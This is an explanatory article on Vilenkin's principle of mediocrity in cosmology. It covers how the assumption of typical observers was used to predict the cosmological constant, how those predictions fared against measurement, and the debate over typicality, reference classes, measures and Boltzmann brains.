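# Vilenkin's principle of mediocrity: predicting from the assumption that we are typical observers

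## What does the principle of mediocrity say, and who counts as typical?

In cosmology, the principle of mediocrity is the assumption that our civilization is typical among all the civilizations that ever exist. The cosmologist Alexander Vilenkin gave it that name in *Predictions from Quantum Cosmology*, a paper circulated in 1994 and published in 1995. He wanted a way to test theories in which our universe is one of many with different physical properties. If we are typical, we should expect to measure roughly what most civilizations measure, so our observations count against a theory in which hardly anyone would see what we see.

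### Constants that may vary

The laws of physics contain numbers, such as the masses of the elementary particles, that physicists have to measure because no established theory supplies them. These numbers are called constants of nature, and several look finely tuned. Vilenkin (2011), in *The Principle of Mediocrity*, gives the example of the neutron, which is slightly heavier than the proton. If the neutron were one per cent lighter, protons would decay into neutrons, nuclei would lose their electric charge, and atoms could not exist. If it were one per cent heavier, neutrons would decay even inside nuclei, the nuclei would fly apart, and hydrogen would be the only element. Another such number is the cosmological constant, the energy density of empty space, which speeds up cosmic expansion when it is positive. It is smaller than simple theoretical expectations by a factor of about 10^120.

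These numbers may not be the same everywhere. The theory of inflation explains how they could vary. It says that the early universe expanded exponentially, driven by an unstable, high-energy state of empty space. When this state decays, its energy turns into hot matter and radiation, and ordinary expansion begins. The decay is a quantum process that happens sooner in some places than in others, and the regions still inflating multiply faster than they decay, so in most models inflation always continues somewhere. Cosmologists call this eternal inflation. It keeps producing "bubbles", and the inhabitants of each would take their bubble for the whole universe. String theory, a candidate for a unified theory of physics, seems to allow as many as 10^500 kinds of empty space, each with its own particles and constants. Eternal inflation would produce bubbles of every kind, and the whole collection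 is called the multiverse. In *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse*, Janssen (2026) stresses that the multiverse is still a hypothesis and that no experiment has verified either it or string theory, although much of the other physics behind the idea is well tested.

Vilenkin's 1995 paper starts from a slightly different picture, in which small, disconnected closed universes appear spontaneously out of nothing and then inflate. He called the ensemble the "metauniverse". The reasoning about typicality is the same in both pictures.

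### What the anthropic principle leaves out

The physicist Brandon Carter had already connected the constants with the existence of observers. His paper *Large Number Coincidences and the Anthropic Principle in Cosmology* (1974) proposed that what we can expect to observe is "restricted by the conditions necessary for our presence as observers", which he called the anthropic principle. One of his illustrations came from the physicist Robert Dicke. The universe is about as old as a typical star's lifetime, and some physicists had taken this and related coincidences as a sign of exotic new laws. Dicke pointed out that much earlier there would have been no heavy elements to make life from, and much later few stars would still be shining, so observers should expect to find themselves in between.

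Carter's wording was loose, though, and many readers took it to mean only that observers find themselves where observers can exist. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Anthropic Bias* (2002), concedes that Carter's definitions can be read this way and that this reading makes them tautologies. A tautology is true whatever we observe, so it can't be used to test a theory. Suppose a constant could lie anywhere between 0 and 1,000 and life requires a value below 100. Read as a tautology, the principle rules out values above 100 but doesn't distinguish between 2 and 90. If a theory predicts that nearly all observers will find a value above 50 and we then measure 2, that ought to count against the theory, but this version of the principle gives us no way to count it.

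Carter meant more than the tautology. In his 1974 paper, he also considered predictions based on what holds in "most" of the universes that observers can inhabit, given some probability measure over universes. In a 2004 talk, *Anthropic Principle in Cosmology*, he described the anthropic principle as an instruction to spread one's initial probability evenly over all observers comparable with ourselves. Vilenkin acknowledges that this is close to his own view. In a 1995 talk, *Quantum Cosmology and the Constants of Nature*, he explained that he chose a new name to distinguish his approach from the common practice of merely giving zero probability to values that rule out life.

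### The formula

The 1995 paper recommends that we think of ourselves as "a civilization randomly picked in the metauniverse". Vilenkin turns this into a probability distribution:

dP(α) = Z⁻¹ × w_nucl(α) × N(α) × dα₁dα₂…

α stands for a set of values of the constants that vary. w_nucl(α) is the probability that a universe with those values forms, or "nucleates". N(α) is the average number of civilizations in such a universe over its entire history, and Z is the number that makes all the probabilities add up to one. The terms dα₁, dα₂ and so on are small ranges of each constant, included because the constants may vary continuously. If there are a finite number of distinct kinds of universe, the probability for each kind is its chance of forming times the number of civilizations it contains, divided by the sum of these products over all kinds.

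An invented case with three kinds of universe shows the effect.

| Kind of universe | Chance of forming | Civilizations in each | Product | Probability that we are in one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 1 | 0.90 | 6% |
| B | 0.09 | 100 | 9.00 | 60% |
| C | 0.01 | 500 | 5.00 | 34% |

The products add up to 14.9, and each percentage is a product divided by that total. All three kinds contain life, so the bare anthropic principle excludes none of them. Nine universes in ten are of kind A, but only about one civilization in seventeen lives in one. Kind C has the most civilizations per universe, but it is too rare to have the most in total. Physicists who held this theory and then measured the constants of kind A would have reason to doubt it, but they would not have refuted it. Some civilizations do live in universes of kind A, and the principle's prediction is wrong for all of them. Vilenkin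 said in the 1995 talk that the predictions are "not guaranteed to be correct" and that one can expect only that, among many, few will fail.

Vilenkin counts civilizations over a universe's whole history because a comparison at one moment makes little sense. Some universes may be collapsing while others still expand, and the answer depends on how one defines time across them. The number of civilizations is also hard to know because we know so little about the origin of life. In *Unambiguous Probabilities in an Eternally Inflating Universe* (1998), Vilenkin addresses this by restricting the method to constants that do not affect how life evolves. The chance of a civilization on a suitable planet is then the same whatever the constant's value, so the number of galaxies can stand in for the number of civilizations. The cosmological constant is one of his examples, and it became the principle's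 main test. Eternal inflation also makes the number of civilizations of every kind infinite. Ratios between infinite numbers have no definite value without a rule for comparing them, called a measure, and cosmologists have not agreed on one.

### An extension of the Copernican principle?

Vilenkin supported his assumption by appealing to the history of cosmology, where assuming that we are average has often proved fruitful. In *Open Universes, Inflation, and the Anthropic Principle* (1998), he calls the principle of mediocrity an extension of the Copernican principle, the assumption that our position in space is not special. He adds that the values we are going to measure are not special either.

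The extension changes both what we are supposed to be typical of and the respect in which we are typical. The Copernican principle concerns places, and the Earth is a very unusual place because almost all of space is nearly empty. Ćirković and Balbi (2019), in *Copernicanism and the Typicality in Time*, note that the claim that our place is typical works only after smoothing out such local features over very large volumes. Vilenkin's principle concerns civilizations, which are concentrated where conditions suit them. In the invented example, a typical civilization does not live in a universe of kind A, even though a typical universe is of that kind.

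The success of the Copernican principle supports the principle of mediocrity less than the word "extension" suggests. Astronomers could check the Copernican principle where they relied on it, by comparing the Sun with other stars or our galaxy with other galaxies. Weatherall (2025) also argues, in *Spacetime Models for Cosmology*, that very little follows from the bare statement that we hold no privileged place. The useful inferences came from more specific rules of method, such as the rule that laws discovered locally apply elsewhere. For example, when distant stars turn out to have spectra like the Sun's, astronomers infer that similar nuclear reactions power them. In a multiverse the constants differ from bubble to bubble, so this rule fails for the quantities that Vilenkin wants to predict, and nobody can observe other bubbles to see whether ours is ordinary.

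Earlier extensions also have a mixed record. The steady state theory of the mid-twentieth century assumed that the universe looks much the same at all times as well as in all places, and cosmologists abandoned it once it was clear that the universe evolves. Carter offered his anthropic principle in 1974 as a reaction against "exaggerated subservience" to Copernicus. His favourite case is a dispute between Dicke and the physicist Paul Dirac, who had predicted that gravity weakens as the universe expands. On Carter's reading, Dirac tacitly treated our epoch as a random moment in cosmic history, whereas Dicke treated it as a moment when observers are likely to exist, and later evidence supported Dicke. This gives some support to counting observers rather than places or times, but it doesn't establish that we are typical observers. In *Are We Typical?* (2007), the physicists James Hartle and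 Mark Srednicki object that we have no data on any other observers.

### Random observers and the reference class

Vilenkin credits Carter, the philosopher John Leslie and the astrophysicist Richard Gott, who had already used similar arguments to estimate how long our species will last. The physicist Don Page developed a version based on typical observations at about the same time as Vilenkin's.

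The best-known general statement of the principle is Bostrom's self-sampling assumption (SSA), under which you should reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your reference class. This class is the set of observers among whom you take yourself to be typical, but SSA doesn't specify which set that is. Garriga and Vilenkin (2007), in *Prediction and explanation in the multiverse*, report the usual complaint that nobody can say whether the class should include chimpanzees. They answer that the ideal class contains exactly those observers who have the same information as you, and that an infinite multiverse has many of them. Since no one can calculate with so narrow a class, they recommend assuming that we are typical in any class we belong to unless there is evidence to the contrary.

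Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, think the choice of reference class matters less than it seems to. They imagine Alice, who was born in Wales and knows nothing about the populations of countries. If her reference class is the people of Wales and the United States, her birthplace is evidence that the Welsh are a large share of the two. If she starts by treating every possible share as equally likely, her probability that Wales is the bigger country rises from 1/2 to 3/4. If her reference class is instead the people of the United Kingdom and North America, her birthplace is evidence that Britons are a large share of the total and that the Welsh are a large share of Britons. The formula looks different because it now covers an additional unknown. They conclude that any class large enough for the question will do, though they argue from examples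 and leave the formal theory for later work.

SSA applies once a theory has fixed who exists. A separate rule for choosing between theories, the self-indication assumption (SIA), treats your own existence as evidence for theories with more observers. If two theories start out equally probable and one has a thousand times as many observers, SIA makes it a thousand times as probable as the other. Critics find this presumptuous, since a philosopher could then settle a question of physics without experiment or observation. The factor N in Vilenkin's formula resembles SIA, but it weights kinds of universe that all exist according to a single theory, whereas SIA weights rival theories of which at most one is true. Garriga and Vilenkin regard SIA as a side issue for their purposes.

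### Civilizations or individuals?

Bostrom counts observers, whereas Vilenkin's 1995 paper counts civilizations. Vilenkin said in a note to that paper that civilizations could be weighted by lifetime or population without changing his conclusions. In later papers he often counts observers too, as in the 2011 article, where the typical thing is "a randomly picked observer in the multiverse".

The two counts can give different answers, as an example from Garriga and Vilenkin shows. A universe contains equal numbers of large civilizations, with L citizens each, and small ones, with S citizens each. Nobody yet knows the size of their own civilization, but each civilization has one astronomer, who will make an observation that reveals it and announce the result. Before the observation, the astronomer should assign a 50% chance to being in a large civilization, because half of all astronomers are.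 An ordinary citizen should assign a chance of L/(L+S), the fraction of citizens who live in large civilizations. If L = 1,000 and S = 10, that is about 99%.

Garriga and Vilenkin reply that the astronomer and the citizen have different information, so their disagreement is not the paradox it may seem. She knows that she is her civilization's only astronomer, and he knows that he is not an astronomer. If all the citizens bet on "large", 99% of them win, whereas if all the astronomers make the same bet, half of them win.

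When we predict a constant of nature, we can reason as a typical individual or as a typical civilization. Garriga and Vilenkin give a reason for counting civilizations: modern measurements in astronomy and particle physics are collective work that takes the resources of a whole civilization, and the results are then available to everyone in it. The same person might therefore bet one way as an individual and another way on behalf of the civilization.

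In *Conflict between anthropic reasoning and observation* (2004), the physicist Ken Olum, a colleague of Vilenkin's at Tufts University, had already argued against giving civilizations this role. He first observes that counting groups goes wrong when the groups are arbitrary. Dwarf galaxies outnumber large ones, yet we shouldn't be surprised to live in a large galaxy, because large galaxies contain most of the stars. A civilization is not an arbitrary group, since its members observe and discuss things together, and Olum addresses this difference with an analogy. Suppose a letter invites you to join an experiment with thousands of other people, who will be divided into groups of 10 and groups of 1,000, with equally many groups of each size. You should be fairly sure of ending up in a group of 1,000. If you land in a group of 10, you should wonder whether the assignment was random or the letter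 accurate, and talking it over with the other nine gives you no reason to stop wondering.

Olum's point is hard to reject for an individual deciding what to believe. Cooperation within a group does not change the odds of being in it, and Garriga and Vilenkin's own citizens reason just as Olum's letter-reader does. The collective bet is the only remaining argument for civilizations, and it is not obvious that a civilization has expectations beyond those of its members.

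For most constants, it doesn't matter whether we count people or civilizations. If the average population of a civilization does not depend on the constant, counting people multiplies every entry in the table by the same number and leaves the percentages unchanged. Garriga and Vilenkin note that the answers differ only when we do not know our civilization's size and the outcome of the measurement is correlated with it, which they consider unlikely. The choice matters a great deal for Olum's question, which is how large civilizations grow. If even a small fraction of civilizations spread across their galaxies, almost every individual belongs to one of those, while a typical civilization may still be as small as ours.

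## How does it predict the cosmological constant, and how well did its predictions do?

Quantum fields fluctuate even in empty space, and the fluctuations carry energy. Vilenkin, in *Anthropic predictions* (2004), explains how physicists estimate the total. Adding up fluctuations of ever shorter wavelength gives an infinite sum, so they stop at the Planck length, about 10^-33 centimetres, below which current ideas of space and time no longer apply. The result is equivalent to about 10^94 grams per cubic centimetre. The measured value is about 7 × 10^-30, more than 120 orders of magnitude smaller. In supersymmetric theories the contributions of different fields partly cancel, but the mismatch is still about 60 orders of magnitude. Until the late 1990s, most particle physicists assumed that some undiscovered principle made the cosmological constant exactly zero.

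### From Weinberg's bound to a prediction

In 1987 the physicist Steven Weinberg asked how large the cosmological constant could be without preventing galaxies from forming. Galaxies grow from slightly denser patches that pull in matter from their surroundings. As the universe expands, matter thins out but the energy density of empty space stays the same, so this vacuum energy eventually dominates. The expansion then accelerates and the patches stop growing, so any galaxies must have started to form by then.

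The most distant galaxies known in 1987 had a redshift of about 4.5, which means that the universe has expanded by a factor of 5.5 since their light left them. Matter was then about 170 (5.5³) times as dense as it is today. Weinberg's more careful analysis showed that preventing galaxies from forming takes about three times as much vacuum energy as this suggests, so he put the limit at about 500 times today's matter density. Astronomers later found galaxies at redshift 10, which raises the limit to about 4,000 times. A negative constant makes a universe collapse, so if life needs roughly the present age of the universe to develop, the constant can't be much below minus one times today's matter density.

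These limits are anthropic bounds. At the upper bound galaxies can only just form, so few observers live in regions with such a value. To find what most observers would measure, Vilenkin applied his general formula to the cosmological constant, ρ:

P(ρ) ∝ n(ρ) × P_prior(ρ)

The prior is proportional to the volume of the multiverse where the constant equals ρ, and n(ρ) is the number of observers who ever evolve per unit of that volume. Nobody can calculate either from first principles, so the prediction needs an assumption about each.

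The first assumption is that the prior is flat, so all values within the anthropic bound are equally common. These values span only 10^-60 to 10^-120 of the range that particle physics would allow, and a smooth function hardly changes over such a small interval. The argument would fail if the prior had a spike or a dip at zero. Martel, Shapiro and Weinberg, in *Likely Values of the Cosmological Constant* (1998), reply that nothing in known physics makes zero a special value. They compare it to the temperature of Antarctic ice, for which zero degrees Celsius is a natural limit but zero Fahrenheit has no special significance.

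Second, Vilenkin assumes that the number of observers is proportional to the share of matter that ends up in giant galaxies like ours, with at least 10^12 times the mass of the Sun.

In 1995 Vilenkin estimated the constant without calculating that share. Few galaxies form in regions where vacuum energy comes to dominate long before the usual time of galaxy formation. Regions where it comes to dominate long afterwards are rare, because the constant must then lie in a very narrow range near zero. Most galaxies should therefore be in regions where it comes to dominate at about the time galaxies form. Vilenkin put this time at redshift 1, when matter was (1+1)³ = 8 times as dense as today. Vacuum energy with 8 times today's matter density makes up 8/9 of today's total density, or about 0.9, the figure in his 1995 paper. He called this an upper bound and added that the actual value was likely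 to be comparable.

The cosmologist George Efstathiou published a detailed calculation in the same year. He counted only galaxies that had formed by the present, whereas Vilenkin wanted to count all that ever form. Efstathiou's original result contained an error, but the two methods give nearly identical answers once it is corrected. Martel and colleagues then derived the probability distribution for the constant from a model of collapsing spheres of matter. They set the strength of the initial variations in density using satellite measurements of the microwave background, the radiation left over from the Big Bang. Before the supernova discovery, they concluded that the values of the constant still allowed by observation were somewhat below the median but reasonably likely.

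### What astronomers measured

In 1998 two teams observing distant supernovae reported that cosmic expansion is accelerating. The simplest explanation was a cosmological constant with about 2.3 times the density of matter, or 70% of the total density.

| Estimate | Multiple of today's matter density |
|---|---|
| Sum of quantum fluctuations | more than 10^120 |
| Weinberg's upper bound, 1987 | 500 |
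| Weinberg's expectation, 1989 | 10 to 100 |
| Vilenkin's rough estimate, 1995 | 8 |
| Median of the fuller calculation, 2004 | about 46 |
| Measured value | about 2.3 |

Vilenkin's estimate was too high by a factor of three or four, which is very good for a problem where the usual estimate is off by a factor of 10^120. He made it before the constant was discovered to be nonzero, when the common expectation was zero. The same reasoning explains why vacuum energy and matter have similar densities now, even though their ratio changes enormously over cosmic history. Vacuum energy should begin to dominate around the time galaxies form, and we live not long after that.

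The fuller calculation agrees less well with the measured value than the rough one does. Its median is about 20 times the measured value, which is low but within the predicted 95% range. The probability density falls as the constant rises, so the lowest twentieth of the range below the median holds at least a twentieth of that range's 50% probability. A value as low as ours therefore has a chance of at least 2.5%. *Scientific alternatives to the anthropic principle*, a critique of multiverse reasoning, cites 5% or 12% from the work of Weinberg and his colleagues, depending on technical assumptions.

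Astronomers already knew that the constant was no more than about four times the matter density, so the risky part of the prediction was that the constant would not be far below that limit. If it had been a hundred times smaller than it is, the probability of a value that small would have been roughly a hundred times lower too, and the prediction would have failed. The prediction therefore passed a real but loose test. No rival has done better, and Janssen reports in 2026 that physicists still have no agreed explanation for the constant's small size.

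### The other predictions of 1995

The 1995 paper made three further predictions. The first concerned the potential of the field that drives inflation, which is the curve describing the field's energy. A flatter potential makes inflation last longer and produces more space and civilizations, so a typical civilization should find an extremely flat one. But if the potential is too flat, the universe is too cool after inflation to produce an excess of matter over antimatter. Vilenkin therefore expected, as his second prediction, that inflation ended near the lowest temperature at which this excess could form, the electroweak scale of about 10^15 degrees.

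The third prediction followed from these. Inflation with such a flat potential would leave density ripples far too weak to grow into galaxies, so something else must have seeded galaxies. The only known alternative was topological defects, such as cosmic strings, which are flaws that a field can leave behind as the universe cools.

The prediction about defects was wrong. Defects would produce a different pattern in the microwave background from the one astronomers see, and in 2013 the Planck satellite team found that they contribute a few per cent at most. The observed ripples match those expected from inflation itself, and in 2011 Vilenkin listed them among inflation's confirmed predictions. These results also count against the extremely flat potential, since he had introduced defects because such a potential could not produce the ripples. Nobody has measured the temperature at which inflation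 ended, so that prediction remains untested, and the principle's reputation rests only on its prediction of the cosmological constant.

### Which galaxies count?

The prediction works well only if most observers live in giant galaxies that formed late. Martel and colleagues showed how much this matters by calculating how large our constant would have to be to equal the predicted median. For a present expansion rate close to the measured one, it would have to be about 4 times the matter density if observers need a small group of galaxies, and 6 times if they need the bright inner part of a large galaxy. If a globular cluster, a ball of stars much smaller than a galaxy, is enough, it would have to be 12 times the matter density.

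Vilenkin offers several reasons to discount small, early galaxies. Their gravity is too weak to keep most of the heavy elements that supernovae scatter. Simulations suggest that a galaxy of 10^9 solar masses keeps about 30% of them and that much smaller ones keep almost none. Early galaxies are also denser, so nearby supernovae and passing stars may threaten life more often. He admits that the loss of heavy elements justifies only a redshift of about 3, when matter was 64 times as dense as today, not the 1 he used. To justify a redshift of 1, he relies partly on the principle of mediocrity itself. The Sun lies in the disc of a giant spiral galaxy, such discs formed late, and if we are typical, most observers live in similar places.

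More recent simulations give stronger evidence of this gap. Barnes and colleagues (2018) simulated universes with up to 300 times our cosmological constant and found that even a tenfold increase has little effect on star formation, because much of it happens before the expansion accelerates. *Do anthropic arguments really work?* (2022) reports that, with a flat prior, the production of observers peaks at 400 to 500 times the measured value. Sorini, Peacock and Lombriser (2024) assumed that the number of observers is proportional to all the stars that ever form. They found a median of 539 times the measured value and only a 0.5% chance of observing a value as low as ours.

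By that count, the prediction fails at the 95% level. The older calculation succeeded because it left out the stars in smaller galaxies. Its defenders now have to show that such stars rarely have observers. Vilenkin presented this in 2004 as a prediction for astronomers to test. Dàvila (2026), in *A critical analysis of cosmological typicality and the anthropic principle*, also objects that counting galaxies is misleading if the chance of life depends strongly on anything else.

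### Other constants and other ways of counting

The standard calculation varies only the cosmological constant. In a real multiverse other quantities would probably vary too, and a change in one can offset a change in another. For example, if the initial density ripples were twice as strong, galaxies would form earlier, and the largest cosmological constant that still lets them form would be eight times as large, because this limit grows with the cube of the ripples' strength.

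Vilenkin responds by predicting the cosmological constant divided by that cube. The measured ratio falls within the 95% range, just as the constant did. This is a weaker prediction than the original, since the ratio could be typical even if both quantities are unusual. *Scientific alternatives to the anthropic principle* concludes that both are about a hundred times smaller than their most likely values if the existence of stars and galaxies is the only requirement. Very strong ripples would also produce dense and perhaps dangerous galaxies, which might make the observed values more typical, but nobody has a reliable estimate of that effect. Varying the masses of neutrinos, light particles that slow the growth of galaxies, causes less trouble and slightly improves the fit.

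In 2001 the physicist Anthony Aguirre raised a harder case, arguing that universes with much more ordinary matter per photon than ours may be better for observers. Vilenkin replies that Aguirre showed only that we can't yet exclude this. But if we can't exclude it, we can't be confident that the prediction holds when the amount of matter per photon varies.

Sandora (2025), in *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability*, tries to use this uncertainty. Sandora lets six constants vary, applies the principle of mediocrity, and asks which assumptions about life make our values reasonably probable. Our values come out improbable under pessimistic estimates of how often events such as stellar encounters and supernovae disrupt life in galaxies. If astronomers confirmed those estimates, that would be evidence against the multiverse. This approach yields many more tests than the cosmological constant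 alone, although each depends on a rough model of habitability.

Starkman and Trotta, in *Why anthropic reasoning cannot predict Lambda* (2006), keep the other constants fixed but change the counting, weighting each universe by the largest number of observations its inhabitants could ever make. Observers can make the most observations by collecting energy and saving it until the universe has cooled as far as it can. A smaller cosmological constant leaves more energy within reach and lowers the final temperature, so it allows more observations. With this weighting, the chance of measuring a constant at least as large as ours is about 1 in 100,000. It rises only to 1 in 2,000 if intelligent life usually appears ten times earlier than it did here.

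Starkman and Trotta claim only that their weighting is no worse than Vilenkin's, but it has two weaknesses. The result depends on the smallest possible value of the constant, which they take from a rough count of the kinds of empty space in string theory. The weighting also counts the observations a civilization could make if it saved energy for an immense time, whereas the prediction concerns what a civilization finds when it first measures the constant. Repeating that measurement a billion times does not give it a billion independent facts. Still, the principle of mediocrity requires a choice of what to count, and their example shows that the numerical answer can depend completely on that choice.

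### The flat prior and the measure

String theory poses a problem for the flat prior. Two kinds of empty space with almost the same cosmological constant may differ in every other respect, so inflation may produce one of them enormously more often than the other. Vilenkin conceded in 2004 that this could destroy the successful prediction. *Predicting the cosmological constant with the scale-factor cutoff measure* (2008), by De Simone, Guth, Salem and colleagues including Vilenkin, reports that a flat prior does hold in a wide class of simple models. It is still unknown whether it holds in string theory.

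A more basic problem is that cosmologists don't agree on a measure. To compare infinite numbers of observers, they count observers up to some cutoff time and then move the cutoff later and later. Because the numbers grow exponentially, most of the observers counted lie just before the cutoff, so the result depends on how time is defined.

In 1995 Vilenkin used proper time, the time shown by clocks that move with the expanding universe. By this measure, new regions appear so fast that almost all observers should live in extremely young ones. We don't, and cosmologists call this the youngness paradox. De Simone and colleagues instead measured time by how much space has expanded. Where the cosmological constant is large, rapid expansion begins early and soon reaches the cutoff, which leaves less time for observers to evolve. This favours smaller values, and the measured one falls within two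 standard deviations of the predicted mean, or within one if life cannot survive in a contracting universe. The fit remains good for minimum galaxy masses from 10^10 to 10^12 solar masses, so it depends less on giant galaxies than the older calculation did. This cutoff also hardly favours long inflation, which removes Vilenkin's 1995 reason for predicting extremely flat potentials.

These results are promising, but they depend on how a clock based on expansion should run inside a galaxy, which is not obvious because matter there has stopped expanding. *Properties of the scale factor measure* (2008) finds rough agreement with observation if one ignores this complication, but a much larger expected value if one follows the treatment of De Simone and colleagues. Vilenkin's 2011 statement that the prediction is "not very sensitive to the choice of measure" therefore looks too optimistic. De Simone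 and colleagues also suggest comparing the predictions of different measures with observation to see which might be correct. That is reasonable when theory offers little guidance, but if cosmologists choose a measure because it gives the right cosmological constant, they can't also count that agreement as an independent success.

### Does dark energy change?

Dark energy is whatever makes the universe's expansion accelerate, and a cosmological constant is the simplest candidate. In 2004 Vilenkin predicted that the density of dark energy would be constant to very high accuracy. If each bubble has its own fixed vacuum energy, the density is automatically constant. If the energy comes from a slowly changing field, the change must be slow enough for galaxies and observers to appear, and in most models it is many orders of magnitude slower than that requires. He noted that models with several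 fields could behave differently. Observations at the time agreed with a constant to within about 10%.

Newer data give some reason for doubt. *Falsifiable anthropic model from the string landscape* (Huang 2026) combines the microwave background with supernovae and with galaxy maps from DESI, an instrument in Arizona that measures the history of cosmic expansion. In Huang's fit, the data disfavour a constant by 2.7 standard deviations. A discrepancy that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, but physicists usually ask for five standard deviations before claiming a discovery. The fit also depends on the kind of change assumed. A slowly rolling field does no better than a constant after allowing for its extra parameter, and a field whose change speeds up does slightly better. The best fit comes from a flexible formula with no well-motivated physical theory behind it.

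If the change is real, the simple models behind Vilenkin's prediction are wrong, but anthropic reasoning could survive. Huang's own anthropic model combines a negative cosmological constant with the positive energy of a very light field, so that every universe eventually collapses. He weights universes by how long they remain habitable rather than by their number of observers, because he thinks nobody can define that number well enough to use it. Matter then makes up between 10% and 90% of the total density in about 40% of cases, so our value of roughly 30% is unremarkable. Given that value, the model favours dark energy whose change speeds up, which better measurements of cosmic expansion could confirm or rule out.

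## Are we entitled to assume that we are typical?

When a theory implies that most observers would not measure what we do, our measurement counts against it only if we have some reason to assume that we are typical. James Hartle and Mark Srednicki challenged this assumption in *Are We Typical?*, and much of the later debate responds to them.

### The selection fallacy

Hartle and Srednicki imagine two theories about the origin of life. One predicts intelligent beings in the atmosphere of Jupiter, which is so large that they would greatly outnumber us. The other predicts none, which would make humans typical of the solar system's intelligent beings. They argue that it would be absurd to conclude that Jupiter is uninhabited merely because we would otherwise be atypical.

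To test a theory, one asks how probable it makes the data, a quantity called the likelihood. Our data include the number of humans, H, but tell us nothing about the number of Jovians, J. Hartle and Srednicki therefore hold H fixed and add up the theory's probabilities for every possible J:

P(data | T) = Σ P(H, J | T)

Two theories that predict the number of humans equally well then come out equal, however many Jovians they predict. Someone who assumes typicality reasons differently: "I might have been a Jovian, so my chance of being human was H/(H+J)." That puts an extra factor in the sum:

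P(data | T) = Σ [H/(H+J)] × P(H, J | T)

If a theory predicts 99 Jovians for every human, the factor cuts its likelihood to a hundredth.

Hartle and Srednicki accept that the factor would be correct if someone had drawn one intelligent being at random from the solar system and found it to be human. But nobody made such a draw, and they call calculating as if someone had the "selection fallacy". They add that both of them are human, yet nobody would apply the factor twice.

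They allow a physicist to prefer theories that make us typical by giving them a higher prior, provided it is clear that this is a preference and not a result of the data.

### Why it is not enough that our data occur somewhere

According to Hartle and Srednicki, all we know is that our data occur at least once. They illustrate this with a universe that goes through many cycles, each either red or blue. Each cycle has a probability p of containing observers. We see red, and we want to compare a theory in which all cycles are red with one in which only some are. If a theory has N red cycles, the probability that at least one of them contains observers is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

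Suppose that p is 1% and that the second theory makes a tenth of the cycles red.

| Total number of cycles | Likelihood if all are red | Likelihood if a tenth are red |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 10,000 | more than 99.99% | more than 99.99% |

Seeing red favours the all-red theory by more than six to one if there are 100 cycles, but favours neither theory if there are 10,000, because somebody almost certainly sees red on either theory. Hartle and Srednicki point this out themselves and add that inflation should produce every conceivable situation in large numbers. By their rule, almost no measurement of the cosmological constant could count against a multiverse in which every value occurs.

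Olum had already shown in 2004 that the problem also affects ordinary physics. His example is the Higgs particle, then undetected. Experiments had put its mass above 115 GeV at 95% confidence. If the mass were only 75 GeV, accelerators should have made many Higgs particles. But their production is a matter of chance, so in an infinite universe some civilizations would run the same experiments and find none. If we could just as well be one of those civilizations, our experiments haven't ruled out 75 GeV, and by the same reasoning no experiment can rule out anything.

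Don Page traces the problem to confusing what exists with what we observe. In *Typicality Defended* (2007), he considers a universe where observers in one region see one set of data and observers in 999 other regions see a second set. Both sets certainly exist, so their probabilities of existing add up to two. But no observer sees both, so the probabilities of observing them should add up to one. Page assigns 0.001 to observing the first set and 0.999 to observing the second.

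He agrees that nothing selected us at random but thinks we should calculate as if something had. He says physicists who believe in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics do much the same, since they think every outcome of an experiment happens but calculate as if only one were selected. Without such a rule, the theory that everything possible exists would be the best one, because it makes every observation certain to occur somewhere.

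Page is right that the probabilities of rival observations must add up to one, but this doesn't establish typicality, since 0.5 and 0.5 also add up to one. He gets 0.001 and 0.999 only by giving all thousand regions equal weight, which he calls reasonable but doesn't derive. His argument shows that we need some assumption about which observers we might be, but not which assumption to make.

### Srednicki and Hartle's second attempt

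Srednicki and Hartle (2009), in *Science in a Very Large Universe*, largely accept this, conceding that asking whether our data occur at least once cannot distinguish between theories when the universe is very large. A theory can describe every copy of us in full without specifying which copy we are, so we have to add a probability for each. They call these probabilities the xerographic distribution, after the process used in photocopiers. A theory and a xerographic distribution together make a "framework", and we test the whole framework against observation. Typicality is the distribution that gives every copy the same probability, and in their view it has to be tested against other distributions.

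Suppose that we are equally likely to be any observer in the universe of 10,000 cycles. Our chance of seeing red is then the fraction of cycles that are red, so seeing red favors the all-red theory by ten to one, however many cycles there are. If we assume only that we are typical of observers who see red, we were certain to see red under either theory, and seeing it again favors neither. The test works only if we compare ourselves with observers who could have seen something else. Olum similarly argues that if we leave out every civilization that has found the Higgs, we learn nothing from our own failure to find it.

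Srednicki and Hartle also grant that every laboratory experiment assumes typicality. In a very large universe, some laboratories get long runs of misleading results by chance, and we assume ours isn't one of them. Srednicki and Hartle still disagree with Vilenkin about what to do when a theory combined with typicality makes a false prediction. They would allow physicists to give up typicality and keep the theory.

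### Boltzmann brains

Boltzmann brains, observers that form by chance, made this disagreement urgent. If the universe expands forever, random fluctuations in nearly empty space should sometimes assemble a brain with false memories. Such events are extremely rare, but with unlimited time there would be infinitely many of them, and some of the brains would have exactly our data. In a universe with only finitely many ordinary observers, a typical observer with our data would then be a Boltzmann brain.

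Srednicki and Hartle (2010), in *The Xerographic Distribution*, describe how to test whether we are Boltzmann brains by waiting a few seconds, since a Boltzmann brain's next experiences would almost certainly be chaotic. The world carries on as before, which refutes the combination of typicality with a cosmology in which most observers are Boltzmann brains. Page gave up the cosmology and concluded that the universe must be limited in time and space. Srednicki and Hartle would rather assume that we are not Boltzmann brains, however many there are. They argue that believing we are Boltzmann brains undermines itself, because our evidence for the theory that predicts them would then be false memories.

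That is a good reason not to believe that we are Boltzmann brains, but it doesn't justify keeping a theory on which nearly everyone with our data is one. Exempting ourselves also removes a test that the theory would otherwise fail. If physicists could do this freely, they could defend a Higgs mass of 75 GeV by saying that our laboratories got unlucky results. Srednicki and Hartle have a partial answer, which is that Boltzmann brains differ physically from ordinary observers, so we can say in advance whom the exemption excludes, whereas unlucky laboratories differ from others only in their results.

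In *Testing typicality in multiverse cosmology*, the philosopher Feraz Azhar (2015) extends the red and blue model to compare typicality with other assumptions. He finds that, for any fixed theory, typicality gives our data the highest likelihood. This is nearly automatic, because he means typicality among observers who have our data, which assigns no probability to our being anyone who saw something else.

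The result can change when we compare different theories. Azhar considers three cycles. A theory in which one cycle is red, combined with the assumption that we are typical, gives a likelihood of p. A theory in which the first two are red, combined with the assumption that we are typical only of observers in those two cycles, gives p(2 − p). If p is one half, the likelihoods are 50% and 75%. Azhar concludes that the principle of mediocrity is more questionable than its defenders claim.

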